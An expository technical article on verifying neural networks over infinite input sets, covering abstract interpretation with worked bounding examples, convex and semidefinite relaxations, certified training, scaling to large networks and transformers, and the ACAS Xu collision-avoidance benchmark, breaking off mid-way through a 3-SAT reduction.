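# Verifying neural networks over infinitely many inputs: abstract interpretation, topological data analysis and adversarial testing

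## What it means to verify a network over infinitely many inputs

Neural network verification deals with claims of the form "for every input in this set, the network's output is acceptable". It grew out of program verification, in which engineers prove that software meets its specification. Ordinary testing runs a network on finitely many inputs, but a camera or an aircraft's sensors can supply infinitely many, or too many to test. Researchers use three kinds of mathematical methods to address the inputs that ordinary testing misses. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced for computer programs in 1977, computes guaranteed bounds on the outputs. Topological data analysis summarises the shape of a set of data points. Adversarial testing searches for the input on which the network performs worst.

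### The network and the claim

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies an activation function to the results. The most common activation is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and constants. The trained network is a fixed function N from inputs to outputs, and with ReLU it is piecewise linear.

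Urban (2025), in *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, works with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden layers, with a ReLU after each of these four sums:

h₁ = a + b + 4 and h₂ = 0.5a + 0.5b + 3

g₁ = 2h₁ + 3h₂ and g₂ = h₁ − h₂

The outputs are y₁ = g₁ − g₂ − 14 and y₂ = 0.5g₁ − 1.5g₂ − 8, and the network chooses the class with the larger output. At a = b = 0.5, y₁ = 5 and y₂ = 0, so it chooses class 1. This calculation checks only one input, while verification must determine whether the network chooses class 1 for every a and b between 0 and 1, a range containing infinitely many inputs.

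A verification claim specifies a set X of inputs and a property, which is a condition that the network's output must meet for every input in X. P is the set of outputs that meet this condition. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) states the task as showing that N(X) ⊆ P, meaning that every output the network N can produce on X lies in P. A single input in X whose output falls outside P is a counterexample and refutes the claim.

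Some researchers state the same property in terms of what must not happen. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines an unsafe set that no output may enter. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the specification files used in the field's annual contest. These files define what would count as a counterexample, and a verifier proves the property by showing that none exists.

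A little algebra is enough to verify the property on Urban's square. None of the four hidden sums is negative there, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the network reduces to an affine function. With s = a + b, the outputs are y₁ = 3s + 2 and y₂ = s − 1. The score for class 1 is therefore higher by 2s + 3, which is at least 3 on the square, so the property holds.

Larger networks don't simplify like this. A ReLU whose input can take either sign on X splits X into two pieces with different formulas, so n such ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. The general verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

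Digital images are finite in number, since a pixel usually takes one of only 256 values, but there are far too many to test one by one. With four pixels there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, images, and a computer that evaluates a billion a second finishes in about four seconds. With eight pixels it needs 585 years. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small test images, has 784 pixels. Even the set of images very close to a given digit is too large. If each pixel can move by a single brightness level from its original value, a change too small to see, it still has at least two possible values, so there are at least 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) did search regions exhaustively by making them discrete, but a grid over all 784 pixels at once would still have at least 2⁷⁸⁴ points.

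### Bounding what nobody can enumerate

The alternative is to run a whole set X of inputs through the network in one pass. The exact output set N(X) is usually too complicated to store, so a verifier computes an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce on X and possibly others. It builds this set from an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes, such as boxes, that a computer can process efficiently.

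For the same network on Urban's square, the choice of shape determines whether the property is proved. The simplest domain keeps one interval for each neuron. It puts y₁ between 0 and 10 and y₂ between −4 and 4. Both bounds are correct, but the intervals overlap, so they don't rule out y₂ sometimes being larger. Urban labels this result a false alarm. A richer domain, which also records how each neuron depends on the inputs, puts y₁ between 2 and 8 and y₂ between −1 and 1. These ranges don't overlap, which proves the property.

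A method is sound if it never declares a property proved when it is false. Both analyses of the square are sound, including the one that failed. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a method complete if it recognises every true property. In practice a complete verifier is one that, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. The interval analysis is incomplete, because it missed a true property. Branch and bound can repair this by splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each one, at a cost that can grow exponentially. (Soundness here usually refers to exact real-number arithmetic. Deployed networks run on computers that round, and Ladner and colleagues warn that close to the boundary of a property the rounding can change the verdict.)

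Proof and search also bound the same quantity from opposite sides. Let v(x) be the amount by which input x violates the property, negative when the property holds with room to spare. For the square, v = y₂ − y₁. Let v* be the largest value of v over X. Testing any input x in X gives a lower bound on v*, because v* is at least v(x). Any over-approximation of the outputs gives an upper bound, because it includes every real output.

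In the example, trying a = b = 0.5 gives −5 and trying a = b = 0 gives −3, so v* is at least −3. The interval analysis allows y₂ to reach 4 while y₁ is 0, so its upper bound is 4. These bounds don't settle whether v* is below zero. The richer domain lowers the upper bound to 1 − 2 = −1, which places v* between −3 and −1 and proves that it is negative. The true value is −3, which the search had already found, but trying individual inputs could not show that no other input gives a higher value.

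Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, built a verifier that computes both a lower and an upper bound in this way. They minimise a safety margin, whereas the account above maximises a violation, so proof gives their lower bound and search gives their upper one. They tested it on ten MNIST images. With perturbations of at most 0.01 per pixel, the bounds proved by CROWN, a widely used bound-propagation method, were on average 0.47 from the true minimum margin. With perturbations of up to 0.1, they were 42.7 away. The corresponding distances for their own search were 0.0004 and 0.43. An exact solver took 161 seconds on average at the larger perturbation size. The sample and the networks were small, but nearly all of the gap between the two bounds came from the proved bound, and the gap grew far faster than the perturbation limit.

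### What each kind of method can return

Abstract interpretation on its own returns "proved" or "unknown". If the computed shape lies inside P, the claim holds for all of X. If part of the shape lies outside P, that part may contain real outputs or only slack, and the analysis can't distinguish between the two. Many verifiers do report counterexamples. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) lists three possible results: a certificate that others can check, a counterexample, or unknown. But a counterexample has to be an actual input, and finding one takes a further step because the shape doesn't supply it.

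Adversarial testing either finds a counterexample or finds nothing. A counterexample is excellent evidence because anyone can run the network on it and check the output. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, and how weak depends on the quality of the search. Li and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent, the standard attack, which repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that most reduces the margin. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a perturbation of 0.03, the attack's bounds differed from the true minimum margin by 0.204 on average, compared with 0.003 for their own search. An attack with errors that large could miss a counterexample in a network whose true worst-case margin is slightly below zero.

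Engineers who test whole vehicles or aircraft call this kind of search falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) contrasts formal verification, which can prove that failures are absent but scales poorly, with black-box methods, which need only the system's inputs and outputs. Engineers can therefore apply black-box methods to systems far too large for formal proof, but these methods can't prove that failures are absent.

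Topological analysis examines the shape of a finite set of points, such as the activations that ten thousand images produce in one layer of a network. Its main tool, persistent homology, records the scales at which components, loops and voids appear and vanish in that set, and plots them in a persistence diagram. The diagram describes only those ten thousand points, and it neither establishes whether a property holds for all inputs nor provides a counterexample. Extending the result to new images requires either a theorem about how much the diagram can change when the points move or a statistical assumption about where new points will fall.

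"Adversarial generalisation testing" is not an established term. The nearest standard term is adversarial generalisation error, which *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) defines as the gap between a network's average worst-case error under small perturbations of its training examples and the same average over the whole distribution from which those examples came. This covers new inputs from the same distribution and attacks within the same perturbation limit. Here, "adversarial generalisation testing" more broadly means searching for worst-case inputs, then checking whether the result extends to inputs, attacks and systems that the search did not cover. A network can remain robust on new photographs and still fail against a new attack, so each extension needs its own evidence.

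### How far a claim reaches, and who picks the input set

Most published results on image classifiers are local. They show, for example, that a photograph of a car and everything close to it get the label "car". cleverhans' *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) contrasts verification, which covers a whole neighbourhood, with testing, which checks individual points inside it. A local proof still covers infinitely many inputs. Researchers attempt one for each image in a test set and report the share that pass.

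Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, objected that this still relies on a finite test set, since robustness holds only around the examples somebody collected. Those neighbourhoods do cover very little of the space of possible images. If MNIST pixels range from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to 0.1, the neighbourhood of an image is a box with sides of at most 0.2, and ten thousand such boxes fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of the space. This fraction overstates the problem, because almost all of the space is noise that no camera would produce. The share of realistic images the boxes cover is more relevant, but nobody can compute it without first specifying which images are realistic.

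A claim about a whole region of inputs, such as every combination of distance, speed and heading within stated limits, does not depend on examples. Singh and colleagues note in their monograph that such global properties give stronger guarantees but are hard to write down for images, where a single pixel has no meaning of its own. "Distance below 500 metres" is a condition on one number, while nobody knows how to state "there is a pedestrian ahead" as a condition on pixels.

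A claim about a system in the world covers more than the network, because it concerns how the network and the physical system it controls affect each other over time, in a closed loop. Corso and colleagues define safety over the system and its environment together, and they treat a failure as a trajectory, a sequence of events that ends badly. Proofs about the network alone don't establish safety in this sense. A car can misread one video frame and come to no harm because it reads the next thirty correctly, and it can also classify every frame correctly but still hit something because its brakes were too weak for its speed.

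A person always has to choose the input set. For images, the usual choice is a perturbation ball, which contains all inputs within distance ε of a given image. Most often, this means each pixel can change by at most ε. The ball is easy to define and works well with the bounding methods, but it excludes the effects of fog, dusk and a dirty lens, which change many pixels by a large amount. Singh and colleagues also describe sets defined by a physical change, such as every rotation of an image within a given angle.

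For controllers that take a few measurements, engineers verify the network over a box of physical states, with a lower and an upper limit on each quantity. Every point in the box has a physical meaning, but some combinations of values may never occur in flight, so a counterexample may describe a state the aircraft cannot reach.

Fijalkow and Gupta proposed letting a generative model define the set of inputs. A generator turns a short list of numbers into an image, so "all images of this kind" becomes "all outputs of the generator", and a verifier can treat the generator and classifier as one longer network. The guarantee then covers every image the generator can produce. Whether it also covers real camera images depends on how faithful the generator is, which has to be tested separately by experiment.

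The fourth common choice is a family of driving scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of an approaching car. A few parameters describe each scenario, such as when the pedestrian steps out and how fast the pedestrian and the car are moving, and a simulator fills in the rest. The network's inputs are the simulated sensor readings, which depend on what the car did a moment earlier. Nobody can list these inputs in advance, which is a large part of why engineers mostly search these families for failures and seldom attempt a proof.

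## An image classifier under small pixel changes: how abstract interpretation computes bounds

A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The perturbation ball of size ε around it is a box in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes and labels this one "car". To prove that the label holds over the whole box, a verifier subtracts the "car" score from each of the other nine scores and shows that all nine differences stay below zero. Each difference is a weighted sum of scores, so the verifier can append the differences to the network as an extra layer. It then has to find an upper bound on each of that layer's nine outputs.

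### From programs to networks

The Cousots' analysis goes through a program one operation at a time. Each operation has a rule, called an abstract transformer, which takes a shape containing all possible inputs to the operation and returns a shape containing all its possible outputs. If every rule is sound, any chain of them is sound too.

Singh and colleagues note in their monograph that neural networks have a great many non-linear steps and usually no loops, and that Polyhedra and Octagons, two classical families of shapes for analyzing programs, suit them badly. According to Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, Pulina and Tacchella were among the first to adapt abstract interpretation to networks, by replacing each smooth activation function with a series of intervals.

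Current verifiers still use bounding rules from 2018 and 2019. In 2018, researchers at ETH Zurich published AI2, which analysed convolutional image classifiers, and DeepZ, which fitted a shape called the zonotope to ReLU and other activations. A different group published CROWN that year, and researchers in Zurich published DeepPoly in 2019. CROWN and DeepPoly bound each neuron from above and below by linear functions of other neurons. Of the verifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe from the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN, while CORA and PyRAT propagate zonotopes.

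### One small network, analysed three ways

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and compute

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

r₁ = ReLU(h₁) and r₂ = ReLU(h₂)

y = r₁ + r₂

The property to prove, y ≤ 2.5, is true because y never exceeds 2. If h₁ and h₂ are both positive, y equals 2x₁, and if only one is positive, y equals that one. In both cases, y is at most 2.

**Intervals.** To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, the interval rule uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. Swapping the ends gives the lower bound. ReLU turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie in [−2, 2], r₁ and r₂ in [0, 2], and y in [0, 4]. However, y cannot reach 4, because h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2, and h₁ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, which makes h₂ 0. The bound is loose because the intervals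 don't record that h₁ and h₂ share their inputs.

A zonotope keeps track of how neurons depend on the same inputs by writing every neuron in terms of shared symbols. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving along each of several directions, called generators, by any amount between −1 and 1. Let e₁ and e₂ be two such amounts, with x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. Then h₁ = e₁ + e₂ and h₂ = e₁ − e₂. These expressions are exact because weighted sums of zonotopes are also zonotopes. The possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form a diamond, and (2, 2) lies outside it.

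ReLU is where the error enters. If l ≥ 0 the neuron passes through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it becomes zero. When l < 0 < u, the graph of ReLU has a bend, which a zonotope can't follow, so DeepZ encloses it in a sloping band:

r = λh + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), and e is a new symbol between −1 and 1

With l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are 0.5. Using e₃ for the first neuron and e₄ for the second,

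r₁ = 0.5(e₁ + e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₃

r₂ = 0.5(e₁ − e₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₄

y = 1 + e₁ + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄

The e₂ terms cancel, and y lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is tighter than the interval one, but the lower bound is looser, because the band includes negative values, which ReLU never outputs. A verifier can run both analyses and keep the tighter bound at each end, which here gives [0, 3].

**Linear bounds.** DeepPoly and CROWN store one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each neuron. ReLU curves upward, so between l and u its graph lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. For l < 0 < u this gives

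r ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

and for the lower bound r ≥ αh, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example the upper bound is r ≤ 0.5h + 1. The verifier then works backwards from the output and replaces each neuron by its bound in terms of the layer before. This is backward substitution:

y = r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Inserting numbers one step too early ruins the result. If the verifier stops at the middle expression and puts h₁ ≤ 2 and h₂ ≤ 2 into it, it gets 4 again. Only when it goes back to the inputs does x₂ cancel. (In a longer sum, a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its lower bound instead of its upper one.)

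The choice of α also affects how tight the bound is. With α = 0 for both neurons, the lower bound on y is 0, which is exact. With α = 1 for both, the bound is y ≥ 2x₁, which only gives −2. DeepPoly chooses 0 or 1 by a fixed rule that keeps the enclosed area small, while α,β-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, which is what the α in its name refers to.

Intervals give an upper bound of 4 on y and both richer domains give 3, so the true statement y ≤ 2.5 remains unproved. Splitting the square into small enough pieces would prove it, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs to split instead of two.

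### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds can become looser with depth even in a network without ReLUs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and every layer replaces its two inputs with their sum and difference. Two layers return 2x₁ and 2x₂, whose true range is [−2, 2], but the computed intervals are [−4, 4]. Every further pair of layers doubles the ratio of the computed width to the true width, so after twenty layers the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges. Schwartz and colleagues call this the wrapping effect. At each layer, the analysis encloses a tilted shape in an upright box, and the next layer tilts that box.

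Zonotopes and linear bounds go through that chain without loss, but they lose precision at ReLUs whose input could have either sign. At h = 0 the true output is 0, while the upper line is at −ul/(u − l), which is 1 for the interval [−2, 2]. That excess widens the ranges in the next layer. Wider ranges loosen the bounds at each such ReLU and leave more ReLUs whose input could have either sign. This explains why CROWN's error grew about ninetyfold when Li and colleagues made the pixel change ten times larger on MNIST. The loss can be worse with other activation functions. Schwartz and colleagues note that CROWN and DeepPoly can give coarse bounds when the input range is wide and the activation function rises and falls.

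### How much of this is unavoidable

Some of the precision that interval analysis loses is unavoidable. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1. On the smaller range [−0.5, 0.5], the function never exceeds 0.5, but interval analysis gives [0, 1], which includes 1. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), by Mirman and colleagues, proves that rewriting a network to compute the same function in a different way can't remove this problem completely. Whenever a ReLU network maps separate inputs to the same output, there is a box strictly inside the region they span for which the interval bounds include that output. The paper's main theorem is that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness claim about those points that intervals can't prove.

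The theorem guarantees that at least one claim is unprovable, but not how many are or whether any of them matter in practice. It also assumes exact real-number arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) shows that in the rounded arithmetic computers use, there is a network for any target function whose interval analysis is exact. The proof constructs this network but gives no way to find one by training, so the practical problem with intervals remains.

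Linear bounds are also limited by how closely a convex region can fit a ReLU. For one ReLU, the tightest convex region around the graph of r against h is a triangle with the sides r ≥ 0, r ≥ h and r ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l). DeepPoly and CROWN each use part of this triangle. A linear-programming solver can use all of it, for every neuron at once, to find the best bound the triangles permit, but this doesn't help in the worked network. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both h₁ and h₂ are 1 and the true y is 2. Each triangle allows r = 1.5 there, which makes y = 3 possible, so no choice of slopes can give an upper bound below 3.

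Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how much the full triangles would improve the bounds on real classifiers. They first showed that the existing verifiers based on linear programming all fit one framework, then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bound the framework allows on MNIST and CIFAR networks. That bound closed little of the gap between the fast verifiers and projected gradient descent. The true answer lies somewhere in that gap, and part of the gap may exist because the attack misses some adversarial examples. Still, Salman and colleagues concluded that this class of methods faces an inherent barrier.

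*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the 2019 barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. The triangle uses only h, the total arriving at the neuron, whereas this method relaxes the neuron as a function of its separate inputs. In the worked network, r₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative. Similarly, r₂ is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is exact and proves the property. The number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method generates only the ones that improve the current bound. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm with these inequalities beat the best result that any algorithm restricted to triangles could reach, so the 2019 barrier limits triangle relaxations but not all single-neuron methods.

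### Keeping the products: semidefinite relaxations

Another way to tighten the bounds starts from an exact description of ReLU. The output r equals ReLU(h) exactly when r ≥ 0, r ≥ h and r(r − h) = 0. Linear methods have to drop the last condition because it multiplies two unknowns. A semidefinite relaxation keeps it by representing each product of two neuron values as a matrix entry and requiring the matrix to be positive semidefinite, as any matrix of actual products is.

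On the worked network a few lines of algebra show what the products are worth. Let s = r₁ + r₂ and d = r₁ − r₂. Adding r₁² = r₁h₁ to r₂² = r₂h₂ gives

(s² + d²)/2 = x₁s + x₂d ≤ |s| + |d|

which rearranges to (|s| − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2. So s, which is y, is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Each step has a counterpart in the matrix, so a semidefinite solver finds a bound at least this good, and 2.41 is enough to prove y ≤ 2.5.

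On larger networks, the standard semidefinite relaxation still leaves gaps between its bounds and the exact answer. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation. It splits each neuron into a positive and a negative part, both at least zero, and requires every entry of the product matrix to be non-negative as well. In earlier ablation experiments cited in the paper, dropping this condition produced relative errors between 100 and 10,000. Across 100 ReLU networks, the paper's bounds were consistently tighter than the standard semidefinite ones and matched the exact answer in 95% of instances.

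The drawback of this method is the size of its matrix. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons, so a classifier with 13.6 million neurons would need more than 10¹⁴ entries, and the usual interior-point solvers take time that grows with the cube of the matrix's side. Zhang and colleagues replace the matrix with the product of a thin, two-column matrix and its transpose, and in their timings the solving time then grew roughly linearly. But the new problem isn't convex, so a solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The value of such a solution isn't a valid bound, even if it is close to the correct one. They therefore add a separate search for a certificate that the solution is globally best, which is needed to prove the bound.

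### Training a network so that the bounds work

A network is easier to verify if it was trained with verification in mind. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, and the resulting networks often fail robustness specifications. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, which makes the network harder to attack, but a verifier usually still can't prove it safe. Certified training runs the verifier at each training step to compute the bound, then adjusts the weights using a penalty based on how far the bound is from proving the property.

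In the worked network, linear bounds give y ≤ 3, but the property requires y ≤ 2.5. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 5/6 lowers the bound to 2.5, which proves the property. The original network already satisfied the property, with a true maximum of 2, so the change was needed only because the verifier's bound was loose. It lowers the true maximum to about 1.67. Training against interval bounds, which give y ≤ 4, would require a factor of 5/8 and lower the true maximum to 1.25. In a classifier, this kind of shrinkage reduces accuracy.

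Training with a tighter verifier often doesn't produce a better network. Singh and colleagues explain in the monograph that precise verifiers involve computations so complicated that the optimiser ends at poor solutions. Precise verifiers also slow training, which calls the verifier at every iteration. Interval bounds are crude but easier to optimise, and much of the research on certified training combines them with more precise methods.

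Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10 networks trained in this way. With changes of up to 2/255, meaning two of the 255 brightness steps, standard accuracy is 83.54% and certified accuracy is 66.04%. At 8/255, a change that a person would barely notice, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%, so the network mislabels more than four in ten unaltered photographs and the guarantee covers about one in three. Ordinary training on the same photographs gives more than 95% accuracy.

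The certified figures are lower bounds on the networks' real robustness. Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 reached the 1,000-second time limit. An image whose check times out doesn't count as certified, although the network may well be robust for that image.

A proof of robustness also does not show what the network relies on. The monograph describes a method that finds the most important parts of a proof and interprets them as image features. For networks with ordinary training, the proofs relied on spurious features. Adversarial training removed some of these. Certified training removed all of them but also removed some meaningful features, which fits with its lower accuracy.

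### Running the analysis on large networks

Backward substitution takes a lot of computation because the ReLU rule needs l and u for every hidden neuron. The verifier has to substitute back to the input from each layer in turn, so the number of steps grows with the square of the depth.

On many networks, the verifier runs out of memory before it runs out of time. VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, takes 150,528 input numbers, and its first layer has 3.2 million neurons. A full table of coefficients linking every input to every neuron would have about 5 × 10¹¹ entries. Nearly all of them are zero, since each neuron depends only on a 3 × 3 patch of three colours, which is 27 numbers. The neurons also share their weights across the image, so the whole layer has only 1,728 distinct weights. During backward substitution, the verifier has to store many more coefficients, because each ReLU has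 its own slope, so the coefficients stop repeating, and because the patches widen with every layer the verifier goes back through.

Which coefficients can be non-zero depends on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the image. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* introduced a system called Scepter that works out this pattern once, generates a program for that architecture, and reuses it for every later image and every retrained version of the network. The graphics processor no longer waits for bookkeeping between calculations, and the bounds are the same as before in exact arithmetic.

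On a processor with 80 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run, Singh and colleagues completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. The largest network that any rival implementation of DeepPoly completed was ResNet34, with about 968,000. The full α,β-CROWN verifier ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. Zonotopes were harder to scale because every ReLU whose input has an uncertain sign adds a symbol that must be tracked through all later layers. Scepter's largest completed DeepZ run was on a ResNet18 with 558,000 neurons. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) addresses the memory limit by spreading one analysis over several processors.

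An analysis can finish without proving a useful property, so a large neuron count doesn't show how much a method can certify. It may return bounds that place every class score between minus a million and plus a million, which are sound but useless. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter certifies both of the large networks, but how much that result shows depends on ε, the size of the pixel change. As ε shrinks, the box shrinks towards a single image and all of these methods become exact, so any image that a network classifies correctly by a clear margin can be certified at some tiny ε. Judging a method therefore requires both the share of images it certifies and the ε used.

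A faster analysis can prove more properties when its bounds are only slightly too loose. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues tested 80 stability properties of a neural quadrotor controller with six inputs and 275 parameters. They split the input set into small regions and computed bounds for each one. The procedure proved all 80 properties within 19 seconds when Scepter computed the bounds, compared with 12 within 25 seconds when it used auto_LiRPA, the library α,β-CROWN is built on.

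### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent vision systems, add operations that the ReLU rules don't cover. An attention layer uses a dot product to score each pair of positions in the input. A function called softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of a set of values.

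An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain neurons by fixed weights, but the dot products in a transformer's attention multiply uncertain neurons by each other. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x · x lies in [0, 1], but an interval analysis that treats the two factors separately gives [−1, 1]. Linear bounds are tighter but can't follow a curved surface exactly, and a single attention score in GPT-2, a language model from 2019, adds up 64 such products. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, identify these dot products as one reason transformers are so hard to verify. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose two families of linear bounds for them with adjustable parameters, like α for ReLU.

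Bounding softmax weights separately adds further slack. Suppose three positions have scores anywhere in [−1, 1] and values 1, 1 and 0, so the output is the sum of the first two weights. Each of those weights can reach 0.787 on its own, so separate bounds allow an output of 1.574, even though an average of these values cannot exceed 1. The true maximum is 0.937. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) traces this kind of slack to verifiers that relax softmax without accounting for how the network uses the result. The paper proves that the exact optimum lies at a corner of the box of scores. Raising a score raises the output if that position's value is above the current average, and lowers it if the value is below. At the maximum, therefore, all positions with values above some threshold have their highest score and the rest have their lowest. For n positions, that leaves about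 n corners to try instead of 2ⁿ. The result is exact only for a box of scores, so it does not recover precision lost earlier in bounding the dot products.

The transformers in the competition are small. Its vision-transformer benchmark has two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which classify images of 3,072 numbers each. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, more than 1,600 times as many.

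Researchers have begun to run bounding methods on language models anyway, with narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a more flexible kind of zonotope, which allows products of its symbols, to GPT-2 small and BERT-tiny, at about 18 seconds per sample. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* covers larger open models by running ordinary zonotopes through one block of layers at a time, at about 1.4 minutes per block for each sample. Bounds on separate blocks don't give a bound on the whole model, because the slack from each block would have to pass through all the later ones.

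A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, its embedding. The input set is usually a perturbation ball, which contains all points close to the original embedding. Most of these points correspond to no word. A small ball may contain no word except the original, and then the certificate doesn't cover even replacing a word with a synonym.

Proofs this intricate need an independent check. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies the effects of removing a skill from a transformer, tests every certified radius with an attack. No attack succeeded within a certified radius, which would have revealed an error. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, however, attacks broke two cases that the method had certified. This can't happen when a sound method is implemented correctly, so either the code was wrong or the attacks tested a different claim from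 the one certified.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) avoids much of the difficulty by changing the model. It replaces the mechanism that handles quotation marks in a network of GPT-2's size with a short symbolic program, and adjusts the rest of the network so that no other route can bypass the program. The resulting three-connection circuit passes its checks, including robustness to continuous changes, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The proof applies to the altered model, not to GPT-2 as released.

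## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks: exact proof and its cost

Triangle relaxations could prove only y ≤ 3 on the worked network, although the tighter bound y ≤ 2.5 holds. Splitting the problem into cases can close such a gap. Since 2017, researchers have measured how much computation this takes on the ACAS Xu networks, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions.

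### The networks and their properties

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns of possible mid-air collisions. ACAS X is its next generation, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its developers precomputed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 MB.

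Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder measured from the aircraft's own heading, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

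Developers had tested earlier versions in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the networks accept continuous inputs, so they could still give a wrong advisory for an input between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties that should hold over whole regions of inputs.

Property 1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below a fixed threshold:

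if ρ ≥ ρ₀, v_own ≥ a and v_int ≤ b, then y_clear ≤ c

Property 3 covers an intruder directly ahead and close, for which the network must never advise "clear of conflict":

if ρ₁ ≤ ρ ≤ ρ₂ and |θ| ≤ θ₀, with further limits on heading and speed, then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

Here ρ₀, ρ₁, ρ₂, θ₀, a, b and c are fixed numbers. A counterexample to property 3 is an input in the box for which y_clear is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. These conditions are linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs, so the ReLUs are the only non-linear part of the problem.

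### Why exact verification is NP-complete

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because it takes only one run of the network. Katz and colleagues showed that finding one is hard by translating 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a ReLU network.

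A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find true-or-false values for the variables that make every clause true. The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2026 verification competition is built on the same idea. Ladner and colleagues describe it as turning a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with v inputs, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. The following construction has those sizes.

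Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not x" is 1 − x. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, use one neuron to compute

ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

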